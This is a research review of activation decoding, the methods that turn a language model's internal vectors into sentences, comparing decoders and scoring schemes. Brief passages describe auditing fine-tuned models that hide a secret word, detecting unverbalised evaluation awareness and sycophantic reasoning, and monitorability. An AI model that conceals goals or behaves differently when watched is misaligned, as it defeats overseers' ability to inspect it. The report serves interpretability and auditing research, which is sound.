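# How accurately language models decode their own activations and those of other models

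## What is activation decoding, and when do the decoder and the subject count as the same model?

Activation decoding is a group of interpretability methods that translate a language model's internal state into sentences. A researcher runs a model on some text, copies a list of numbers (an activation) from the middle of its computation, and gives it to a language model, which answers a question about it. The model under study is the subject, and the model that answers is the decoder. In the first of these methods, from 2024, the two were usually the same network. Researchers have since tried fine-tuned copies of the subject, closely related models, larger models and models from unrelated families as decoders, and the accuracy they report varies considerably.

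An older tool for the same job is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is positive. A probe needs labelled examples and can only choose among its labels, while a decoder accepts open questions. But a decoder is itself a language model with its own knowledge of the world, and it will produce a fluent answer whatever vector it receives.

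### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and often retrieves factual knowledge. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the vector after layer ℓ as a running total:

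h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, its embedding. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

These models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only the current word and the words before it. The activation at the last word of a phrase can carry information about the whole phrase, because attention can gather it from the earlier words. This is why most decoding experiments take their vector from the end of a name or sentence.

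### One vector from start to finish

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the whole procedure, with Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, as both subject and decoder. The researchers ran the model on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the vector at the final token from one of the early layers. Then they wrote a second prompt with three examples, each a name followed by a short description, and ended it with a bare "x". They ran the model on this prompt, replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one, and let the computation continue. The model followed the pattern and described whatever the saved vector represented.

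Given a vector from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. It described a country in Europe from the layer-3 vector, a title for female sovereigns and queens consort from layer 4, and the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales from layer 5. The description first identified Diana herself at layer 6, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The sequence shows that the phrase's meaning builds up token by token across the layers, from "Wales" backwards.

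The second prompt never mentioned Diana, so her identity must have come from the vector. Her dates may instead have come from the decoder's remaining layers, which still run after the insertion and, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, can add information. The procedure therefore shows that a fact can be recovered from the vector with the help of the rest of the network, which is weaker evidence than showing that the vector stores the fact.

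### Four methods

Patchscopes is less a single method than a template with five settings:

- the target prompt, which is the text the decoder reads
- the position in that prompt where the vector goes
- the map, a function applied to the vector on the way
- the decoder
- the layer of the decoder at which the vector enters

In the Diana example, the prompt was the list of names and descriptions, the position was the "x", the map left the vector unchanged, the decoder was Vicuna 13B, and the vector entered at the layer it had come from. The decoder extracts one attribute of a country if the prompt is instead "The largest city in x". The template reduces to the logit lens if the vector is placed at the last layer. The logit lens is an older technique that shows which next token the model would predict if it stopped early. The method needs training only if the map does.

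Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently arrived at nearly the same idea but kept most of the settings fixed. The decoder is always the unchanged subject model. The prompt contains a placeholder in place of a message, followed by a request to summarise the message. In their main experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they repeated the placeholder five times and inserted the same vector at all five positions at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They hypothesised that because every layer adds to the same residual stream, vectors from different layers share a common format, so an early layer can process a vector from a late one. To check whether the decoder was adding text that didn't come from the vector, they computed how much the insertion raised the probability of each output word compared with the same prompt without it. If the output is a sentence about Mount Everest as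 a tourist attraction, this score can separate the part that came from the vector (perhaps only the name) from the part the decoder added because such sentences usually continue that way.

An unmodified model has not been trained to interpret activations inserted into its prompt, and Barez and colleagues consider this the main weakness of Patchscopes. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) addressed it by training the decoder. They call the task of answering open questions about activations LatentQA, and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. To make one, they gave the subject an instruction, for example to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and stored the resulting activations. A commercial language model that could see the instruction then wrote a question about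 how the assistant would reply, along with the correct answer. The decoder was trained to give that answer from only the activations and the question. LIT takes the vectors from every token position at the chosen layer of the subject, where Patchscopes and SelfIE normally take one, and inserts them at the bottom layer of the decoder.

This kind of training mostly uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA with an inner dimension of 16 trains about 131,000 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Removing the correction restores the original model.

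Activation oracles are LIT decoders with much broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them with LoRA on about a million examples (some 65 million tokens) of three kinds. The first was Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, such as one telling the assistant to talk like a pirate. The second was yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets. The third was context prediction, in which the decoder received the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write out the tokens just before or just after them. Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can provide more examples. The activations came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject, and the decoder's prompt named the layer, followed by a row of placeholders and the question.

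Vectors from different layers differ in length, sometimes greatly, and an oversized vector can swamp the prompt around it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescaled each one as it went in:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's existing activation at the placeholder, v is the subject's activation, and the double bars stand for length. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. For example, if v has length 200 and h has length 10, the formula scales v down by a factor of 20. They added the rescaled v to h because replacing h, as LIT does, had made the activations grow too large during training.

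They also inserted the vector after the decoder's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), which improved the result on one of their tests by 11% compared with layer 0. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this helps because the residual stream changes direction sharply at the first layer and only gradually afterwards, so a vector from mid-model fits better after that change. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) noticed little difference between the first few layers with an untrained decoder, so the effect may depend on the training. If Bauer and colleagues are right, a vector inserted at the wrong depth can be in the wrong coordinates even when the decoder has exactly the subject's weights.

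### From identical weights to unrelated families

Papers use conflicting names for the two models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the subject the "source" and the decoder the "target", while Li, Guo and colleagues call the subject the "target". *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) calls the subject the "donor", and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it the "monitored model". The pairings of subject and decoder also vary in ways that a division into "same" and "different" does not capture.

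This report counts two cases as same-model decoding. In the closer pairing, a model decodes its own activations, as in SelfIE and the Diana example. In the other, the decoder is a copy of the subject, fine-tuned only to decode while the subject stays frozen. LIT works this way, and Anthropic's summary of activation oracles describes the decoder as "typically initialized as a copy" of the subject. Li, Guo and colleagues concede that this second case is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes what the copy outputs, but the copy starts with the subject's coordinates and knowledge.

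It is less clear whether the decoder and subject count as the same model when the subject has been fine-tuned separately. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, then used it without further training on twenty versions of Gemma that had each learnt to hint at a secret word without stating it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which an oracle made from the base model received activations from a fine-tuned variant and was asked whether that variant believed it was in evaluation or deployment. In both cases the decoder and subject share an ancestor, but the decoder never had the subject's final weights. This pairing is very important in practice because auditors often want to know what fine-tuning has put into a model.

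The decoder and the subject are less alike when they are sibling models from the same family. With Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, Li, Guo and colleagues trained decoders from Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, and its chat-tuned version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and, from outside the family, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier used Vicuna 13B to decode activations from Vicuna 7B. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, passed activations from Llama to Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* extends decoding across families to several model families, using adapters trained at scale.

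| Pairing | Example (subject → decoder) | Adapter | Type of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Vicuna 13B → Vicuna 13B | None | Same-model |
| Copy fine-tuned to decode | Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B with LoRA | None | Same-model |
| Copies fine-tuned for different ends | Gemma-2-9B-IT with a secret word → oracle from plain Gemma-2-9B-IT | Usually none | In between |
| Sibling | Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3-8B | None in the tests so far | In between |
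| Larger model of the family | Vicuna 7B → Vicuna 13B | Needed | Cross-model |
| Unrelated family | Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen3-8B | Needed, or left to fine-tuning | Cross-model |

An adapter is a trained map from the subject's vectors to vectors that the decoder can use. One is needed when the two models' vectors have different widths, because a list of 4,096 numbers does not fit a slot for 8,192. Equal width does not remove the need. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives equal dimensionality as the reason the vector can be inserted directly, but equal dimensionality ensures only that the vector fits, not that the decoder can interpret it.

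Suppose we rotate a model's residual stream, so that every activation h becomes Rh for some rotation R. To compensate, we replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WR⁻¹, and multiply each matrix that writes to it on the left by R. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, because WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The two models have the same width and knowledge, but if we insert the new model's activation into the old one, the old matrix computes WRh instead of Wh, so the result is scrambled. There is no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starting points to have the same orientation, even if their widths match. A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's orientation and presumably mostly keeps it, which is why researchers are willing to skip the adapter in that case.

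In the thought experiment, the right adapter is R⁻¹. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so researchers usually fit an affine map, Ah + b, in one of two ways. They can run both models on the same text and fit A and b so that the subject's vectors land as close as possible to the decoder's, which takes no question-and-answer data. Or they can train the map together with the decoder, using the errors in the decoder's answers. For the 70B decoder, Li, Guo and colleagues tried a linear map trained the second way from a random start, and another that was first fitted by matching activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used an affine map for Patchscopes but trained the LIT decoder directly on the other model's activations, so the decoder had to learn the conversion during fine-tuning.

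A sibling shares the subject's coordinates and most of what the subject learnt from its training data. If a sibling decodes well, a researcher can't tell from that alone which of the two was responsible.

### How researchers score the answers

Answer match is the simplest measure. The question has a known answer, such as a country's currency, and the decoder scores a point if that answer appears anywhere in the first 20 or so tokens of its output. This works for facts but not for summaries.

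In several experiments, the decoder describes a direction in activation space instead of a whole activation. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called an SAE feature. The dictionary that Li, Guo and colleagues used has about 131,000 entries for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation. If a feature is strongly present on the tokens Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a fair description is "city names". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, supplies such descriptions as reference answers.

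A language-model judge can compare the decoder's description with the reference. The judge in Li, Guo and colleagues' study gives marks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it agreed with human raters 81.25% of the time. The simulator score does not use the reference. Another language model, the simulator, uses the decoder's description to predict how active the feature should be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the true activity, which is the dot product of the feature's direction with the activation at each token. A description worded very differently from the reference can still score well if it predicts the feature's activity. A perfect score is unattainable in practice because the simulator makes errors and many features are hard to describe briefly. The Neuronpedia references themselves scored 43.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

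For longer answers, some papers measure overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of each text that the sequence covers into one score. If the reference is "formal and professional", the answer "the tone is professional" scores 0.29, while the wrong answer "formal and unprofessional" scores 0.67. BERTScore compares words by their vectors in a separate language model, so synonyms can raise the score. Neither score is a percentage of correct answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports BERTScores below zero for its weakest methods.

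### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Papers can measure "accuracy" on country currencies differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the vector at each layer of the decoder in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs contained the answer, whereas a LIT decoder gets one attempt. Extra attempts can raise measured accuracy substantially. If each of 32 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 81% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it always favours the method with more attempts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only facts that the subject could state when prompted normally, which removes cases that no decoder could get right.

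Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran Patchscopes under two protocols, using the same Llama model and the same questions about which sport an athlete plays. It scored 0.73 when vectors could be inserted at any decoder layer and the results were averaged over the subject's layers 1 to 15. It scored 0.22 when a single vector from the subject's layer 15 was inserted only at the decoder's first layer.

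The choice of metric can matter just as much for trained decoders. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an activation oracle could tell if a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning skewed towards pleasing the user. It answered correctly 50% of the time, which is chance level. But oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, and how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic reasoning well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On another task, explaining why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the same kind of oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the activations of the last fifty tokens.

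*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes scores for older methods comparable by retraining LatentQA decoders and activation oracles on its own data and giving every method a single vector from the last token. These are not the scores of the original methods, though, since LIT was built to read a vector for every token. To learn how the decoder's relationship to the subject affects decoding, the most useful experiments change only the decoder and keep the subject, vectors, questions and measure fixed, but there are few of them.

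## How well does decoding work without training the decoder, within one model and between relatives?

The earliest accuracy figures for activation decoding come from models used as decoders without further training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests in 2024. In most of them a model decoded its own activations, and in a few a larger relative decoded them.

### Recovering the next token

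An activation from the middle of a model may already determine which token the model will predict next. To test this, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and replaced the last token with the activation. They counted how often the decoder's top-ranked token matched the subject model's prediction. They compared the results with those of the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through an affine map trained to imitate the final layer.

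The test covered LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. From layer 10 onward, the Patchscopes prompt beat both lenses on all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did poorly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the others.

Some of this advantage probably comes from extra computation. Both lenses map the activation directly to the output, but Patchscopes inserted it into the decoder at the layer it came from and ran it through all the remaining layers, the same ones that processed it in the original run. The test therefore shows that the subject can usually finish its prediction from one vector, without the preceding words. Only the subject or a close copy has layers that fit the vector this exactly, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outside decoder would do.

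### Extracting facts

The attribute tests are closer to what people want from a decoder. GPT-J read a passage that mentioned, say, a country, and the researchers took the activation at the last token of the country's name. They inserted it into a prompt about the country's currency and scored the output by answer match. The tests covered 12 kinds of fact and 1,453 examples, with a linear probe for comparison. The scores are averages over all the layers the activation could come from. Seven tasks showed a significant difference:

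| Task | Probe (%) | Patchscopes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical food of a country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| General category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

Patchscopes did better on six of the twelve tasks and worse on one. It worked best with activations from early and middle layers and less well with those from later layers, where Ghandeharioun and colleagues think activations shift towards predicting the next token.

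The probe was a weak baseline, though. Half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and the probe trained on only two thirds of them at a time. A probe also can't output an answer that was absent from its training examples. It scored zero on capital cities, because each country has a different one, while Patchscopes scored 61.6%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left such tasks out of the main comparison, but the probe's low score on chief executives probably has the same cause. Being able to give any answer is an advantage of a decoder, but it isn't evidence that the decoder extracts more from the vector.

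### A hit at any layer

The scoring also favoured Patchscopes over the probe, because a hit at any decoder layer counted. GPT-J has 28 layers, so Patchscopes had 28 attempts at each activation, while the probe had one.

The rule raises scores most when there are few possible answers. A substance is usually solid, liquid or gas, so a decoder that didn't use the activation and named different phases at different layers would often score a hit. Patchscopes' 91.9% on this task had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across the layers the activation came from, compared with 5 to 19 points on the other tasks. Either lucky hits or a fact that is easy to decode from every layer would produce this pattern. Running the same test with random vectors would distinguish these explanations.

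Ghandeharioun and colleagues relaxed the rule further for two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They chose 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. They counted a question as correct if any combination of source layer and insertion layer produced the right answer, which allowed 1,600 attempts per question in a 40-layer model. Accuracy was 50%, compared with 19.6% for an ordinary prompt and 35.7% for a prompt that told the model to think step by step, each with one attempt per question.

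Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 500 questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. The model had to answer at once, without writing "Plato". They then used untrained SelfIE to decode the activation at every layer and token, ten times each, and searched the descriptions for the missing name. It appeared at least once for 56.4% of the questions. But among questions where both untrained SelfIE and a trained version succeeded, only 0.38% of the untrained descriptions, about one in 260, contained the name. This makes the method of little use to an auditor who doesn't already know the answer.

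*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports both the share of examples in which at least one insertion produces the answer and the share of all insertions that produce it.

Choosing one layer for a whole test is a milder form of selection, because the choice cannot change from question to question, but it can still change the score a lot. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), a trained decoder for Qwen3.6-27B identified the subject's secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time from activations halfway through.

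### SelfIE's two-answer test

Chen and colleagues tested whether SelfIE could identify if an object in a text adventure game, such as a wooden door, was open or closed. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat read a log of the game followed by the object's name. The researchers then inserted the activation from that name into a prompt that asked the model to choose between "open" and "closed". They had balanced the data so that a probe could not predict the answer from the name or the log alone.

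The decoder was right about 60% to 80% of the time on 3,400 cases, where chance is 50%, and did better on activations from later layers. Overall, SelfIE performed about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. It worked best when the vector was inserted within the first 20 of the model's 80 layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that information inserted later cannot reach the final token in time to affect the answer.

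The 7B and 13B versions of the model, each decoding its own activations, scored lower than the 70B version. Much of the difference came from replies that ignored the instruction to choose one of the two options. These made up 27% of the 7B model's replies, 18% of the 13B model's and 4% of the 70B model's. Among replies that followed the instruction, all three models had similar accuracy, so a larger decoder can score higher without extracting more from the activations.

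Chen and colleagues also checked whether the decoded content affects behaviour. They instructed the model to value humans above aliens, then edited layer 6 to produce an activation that SelfIE decodes as a statement about equality. The edited model gave humans and aliens equal priority in 96 of 100 new scenarios, compared with 1 of 100 after an edit with randomly chosen activations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because the decoded activation had the expected effect on the model, but the test covered only one preference.

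### The length of the inserted vector

Untrained decoders are also very sensitive to the scale (length) of the inserted vector. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied this with SAE features from Gemma 2B. A feature is a direction with no natural length, so they had to choose one. The model gave contradictory explanations at low scales and generic ones at high scales, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The best scale differed from feature to feature. The wrong explanations at low scales are fluent, so a reader can't recognise them from the wording.

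Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for ways to identify a good scale without knowing the right answer. They measured how similar the decoder's internal state was to the feature just before the decoder answered, which indicates whether it had registered the vector. They also measured how certain the decoder was about its first word. They used both measures to pick three of 32 explanations for each feature. As judged by Llama 70B, these agreed with Neuronpedia's labels about 54% of the time.

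This figure is hard to interpret because the judge made mistakes and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers examined 100 features for which the judge had found no agreement among the 32 explanations. On a strict reading, only the decoder was right for 20 features, only Neuronpedia was right for 21, and both were right for 39. For ten of those 39, the correct explanation was not among the top three.

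*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) turned amplification into a method for decoding what a single MLP adds to the residual stream, which Patchscopes almost never describes sensibly. Jacobi and Niv hypothesized that the features in an MLP's output are too weak for the decoder to pick up, so they multiplied the vector by up to 15 before inserting it. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the MLP output at layer 5 decoded as a chemical compound with a factor of 3, a rock band with a factor of 9 and a band from California with a factor of 12. Amplification also helped with some whole activations. The layer 4 activation for "Alexander the Great" decoded as Barack Obama without amplification and as an ancient Greek king when tripled.

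An MLP interpretation counted as a success if its similarity score, from a model that compares sentences, reached 0.3. Superscopes had significantly more successes than Patchscopes. But Patchscopes is Superscopes with a factor of 1, so it had one attempt, while Superscopes had at least six, including that one. This is the same problem as counting a hit at any layer. The software also uses similarity scores to choose the best factor, and it is unclear how that would work for a vector whose meaning nobody knows.

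On harder tests, untrained SelfIE can do poorly even when several scales are tried. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vectors that represent the topics of Wikipedia articles, then checked whether the right topic was the closest match to the model's description. With six scales to choose from, untrained SelfIE identified 1.3% of the topics. They then trained a simple map, αh + b, which multiplies the vector h by one number and adds a fixed vector b. With this map, the same frozen model identified 79.4%. The gap was smaller on one set of SAE features, where the researchers generated texts from each description and measured how many activated the feature. The rate was 36.4% for untrained SelfIE and 59.2% for the best simple map.

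In a separate comparison on SAE features, b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the training objective. Because b is the same for every input, it can't carry information about a particular activation. This suggests that much of the information was already present and that the decoder could use it once the vector was in a suitable form. A low score from an untrained decoder is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information. An untrained decoder is also an easy baseline to beat, which matters because Li, Guo and colleagues compare their trained decoders with methods of this kind.

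### A larger relative as the decoder

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to decode activations from Vicuna 7B, and Pythia 12B to decode activations from Pythia 6.9B. Activations have 4,096 numbers in the smaller model of each pair and 5,120 in the larger, so the researchers fitted affine maps between the models' layers. They had 10,000 text samples for fitting the maps. That is few when each of the 5,120 output numbers depends on 4,097 coefficients, and more text might have given better results.

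They first repeated the next-token test. With the best combinations of layers, the decoder's top guess was right up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia, but these scores are not typical of all combinations. Inserting the vector into an early layer of the larger model worked best, as in SelfIE. The top guess was also right more often when the two layers were at corresponding depths, which suggests that the smaller and larger models process text in similar stages.

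The other test was entity description, with the prompt from the Diana example. The researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and used ROUGE-L to compare the decoder's descriptions with short descriptions from Wikipedia. When the Vicuna models decoded their own activations, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Scores were much lower for the least popular entities.

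The fall may come from the placeholder "x". If a vector replaces it at layer 7, the earlier layers have already processed the "x", and the words that follow can still draw on those results. When decoding "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described the hotel company from the layer-4 activation, the socialite from layers 5 and 6, and a "placeholder for a variable or concept" from layer 7.

Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and rare entities. The larger Pythia did not bring the same improvement. It was also worse than the smaller Pythia when each decoded its own activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger Pythia is biased towards producing output at the expense of interpreting the input.

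Vicuna 7B was not the best decoder of its own activations, as each small model should have been if exact coordinates were the main factor. In both pairs, the outcome followed how well the larger model did the task on its own activations. The metric may explain some of this, because a model that knows more about an entity can write something closer to Wikipedia's description from the same vector. The experiment did not control for the decoder's knowledge. Two other similarity measures showed the same trends, but they also reward extra knowledge.

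### From relatives to unrelated models

The two Vicuna models have different widths, so they can't have started training from the same weights. The Vicuna result therefore shows that a decoder does not need the subject's exact coordinates if a simple map can convert them. Later work on other model internals supports this within families. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps to transfer SAEs between models of different sizes, and found that small and large models learn very similar representation spaces. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) found substantial linear structure between the cached attention keys and values of models such as Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B.

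But related models share much more than representations that can be converted into each other. The two Pythia models were trained on the same text, and the two Vicuna models also shared their chat training. The models in each pair use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Their activations therefore correspond token by token, which makes it easy to fit a map between them. The shared tokenizer also allows the simple form of the next-token test, since both models choose from the same list of tokens.

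A model from another family may split a name into different pieces. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the split affects how the name's meaning builds up across the layers. The Vicuna and Pythia experiments can't show how much accuracy would fall without shared text or a shared tokenizer, because the models in each pair share both.

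A failure between unrelated models would be just as hard to interpret, because untrained decoding often fails even within a single model, where the coordinates match as closely as possible. A trained map can fix much of that failure, so a fair comparison would give the same-model decoder one too. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a badly scaled vector for an incompatible representation space.

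Hussein and colleagues left decoding across model families as an open question in 2024, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied it the next year by running Patchscopes from Llama to Ministral. Outside activation decoding, *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models* reports that an affine map between the final-layer activations of two independently trained models sometimes allows text generation across them. Final-layer activations are probably the easiest to convert, because they mainly determine the next token. But auditors mostly want to decode the middle layers, where an activation may represent a person, a plan or a secret word that the model never writes.

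## Does a model trained to describe its own features beat other models trained to do it?

An untrained decoder can fail even on its own activations, so a fair comparison requires training all the decoders. Li, Guo and colleagues did this with one subject model, one task and five decoders. They were testing what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. The subject beat the decoders from outside its immediate family, on some tests by a factor of two or more. But closely related models did about as well as the subject, so the advantage seems to belong to the family more than to the subject itself.

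### One subject, five decoders

The subject was Llama-3.1-8B. Li, Guo and colleagues took feature directions from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model, and the matching descriptions from Neuronpedia. Each training prompt asked what a feature meant at a given layer, with the feature's direction inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. The decoder had to output the description. Training minimised this quantity, averaged over features:

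loss = −log p(E | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

Here v is the feature's direction, ℓ is its layer, E is the description and p is the probability the decoder gives to that description. Π_ℓ is a linear map from the subject's width to the decoder's, with a separate map for each layer. The 8B Llama decoders do not use this map.

All the features came from the residual stream. In early trials with features from other parts of the model, the decoders reproduced the descriptions poorly. The researchers suspect that a vector has to enter the same kind of location it came from, and the embedding layer is part of the residual stream. The layer number in the prompt mattered little. Removing it left 77.3% of the tokens in the decoder's descriptions unchanged, and giving a wrong number left 75.2% unchanged.

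They chose decoders that differ from the subject in different ways:

- Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and nearly the same training. Meta later trained Llama-3.1-8B on longer texts and more languages.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the subject with chat training added.
- Llama-3.1-70B had a similar training regimen but has 80 layers instead of 32 and is twice as wide.
- Qwen3-8B is close to the subject in size, but Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama.

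The fifth decoder was a copy of the subject.

The tests used three kinds of vector: 1,550 SAE features that the decoders had not seen (50 from each layer), full activations from web text, and differences between the activations for two prompts with one name changed, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The decoders had trained only on SAE features, so the other two kinds tested whether the skill carried over. No reference descriptions exist for those two kinds, so Li, Guo and colleagues used the simulator score.

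| Decoder | Unseen features, judge | Full activations, simulator | Differences, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 53.9 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
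| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

All scores are out of 100, but the judge and the simulator measure different things, so scores can only be compared within a column. The nearest-neighbour rows show a baseline with no decoder, which copies the description of the training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the new vector.

### The siblings roughly tie with the subject

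Llama-3-8B was within a point of the subject on all three tests. The Instruct model was slightly ahead of the subject on unseen features and two to three points behind on the other two tests. Standard errors in the judge column are about one point, so the judge's scores don't distinguish the three models. These results don't support the hypothesis if it means that a model decodes itself better than any other model could. Li, Guo and colleagues describe the subject's features as best explained by the subject "and its variants".

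Pepper and colleagues provide separate evidence that sibling models can use each other's vectors. Their decoder was a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one set of their features came from Llama Scope, whose SAEs were built on the base model. They trained only the map αh + b from their earlier test, which has 4,097 parameters. When they generated texts from the resulting descriptions, 46.1% of the texts activated the feature, compared with 36.6% for the original labels. The map can scale and shift a vector but can't rotate it, so it could not have corrected for chat training that rotated the model's coordinates. The Instruct model must therefore have roughly kept the base model's orientation.

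### Outside decoders do much worse on full activations

Qwen3-8B reached about 92% of the subject's score on unseen features, but only about 42% on full activations and 38% on differences. Someone who saw only the feature results would have thought the two models decoded almost equally well.

The 92% somewhat overstates how close Qwen came to the subject, because even poor descriptions score well above zero. The judge rates descriptions from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. Under its instructions, the judge gives "dogs and cats" a 2 when the right answer is "farm animals", and chooses 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5. Untrained SelfIE scores the equivalent of 40 out of 100. Qwen scored 11.8 points above the nearest-neighbour score of 58.5, and the subject scored 17.7 points above it, so Qwen's gain was about two thirds of the subject's.

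On full activations, Qwen did worse than copying a description from the nearest training feature, and worse than untrained SelfIE, which scored 43.3 with the subject as its own decoder. SelfIE beat every trained decoder from outside the 8B Llama group. Starting the 70B model from a better map raised its score considerably but still left it almost ten points behind SelfIE. SelfIE benefited from a scoring method that counted the best of five scales, as in the tests of untrained decoders, but that is unlikely to explain its 22-point lead over Qwen. The simulator used for scoring should have favoured the trained decoders, because Li, Guo and colleagues trained it with Neuronpedia labels and it may work best with descriptions in the style those decoders had learnt.

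Training raised the subject's score on unseen features by 36 points over untrained SelfIE, but its score on full activations by only 6.4. The subject could therefore do most of what it did with full activations before any training. This may explain Qwen's drop. The subject's layers already process vectors of this kind, so a vector unlike anything in the training set can still have a sensible effect, whereas Qwen can use only what it learnt from SAE features.

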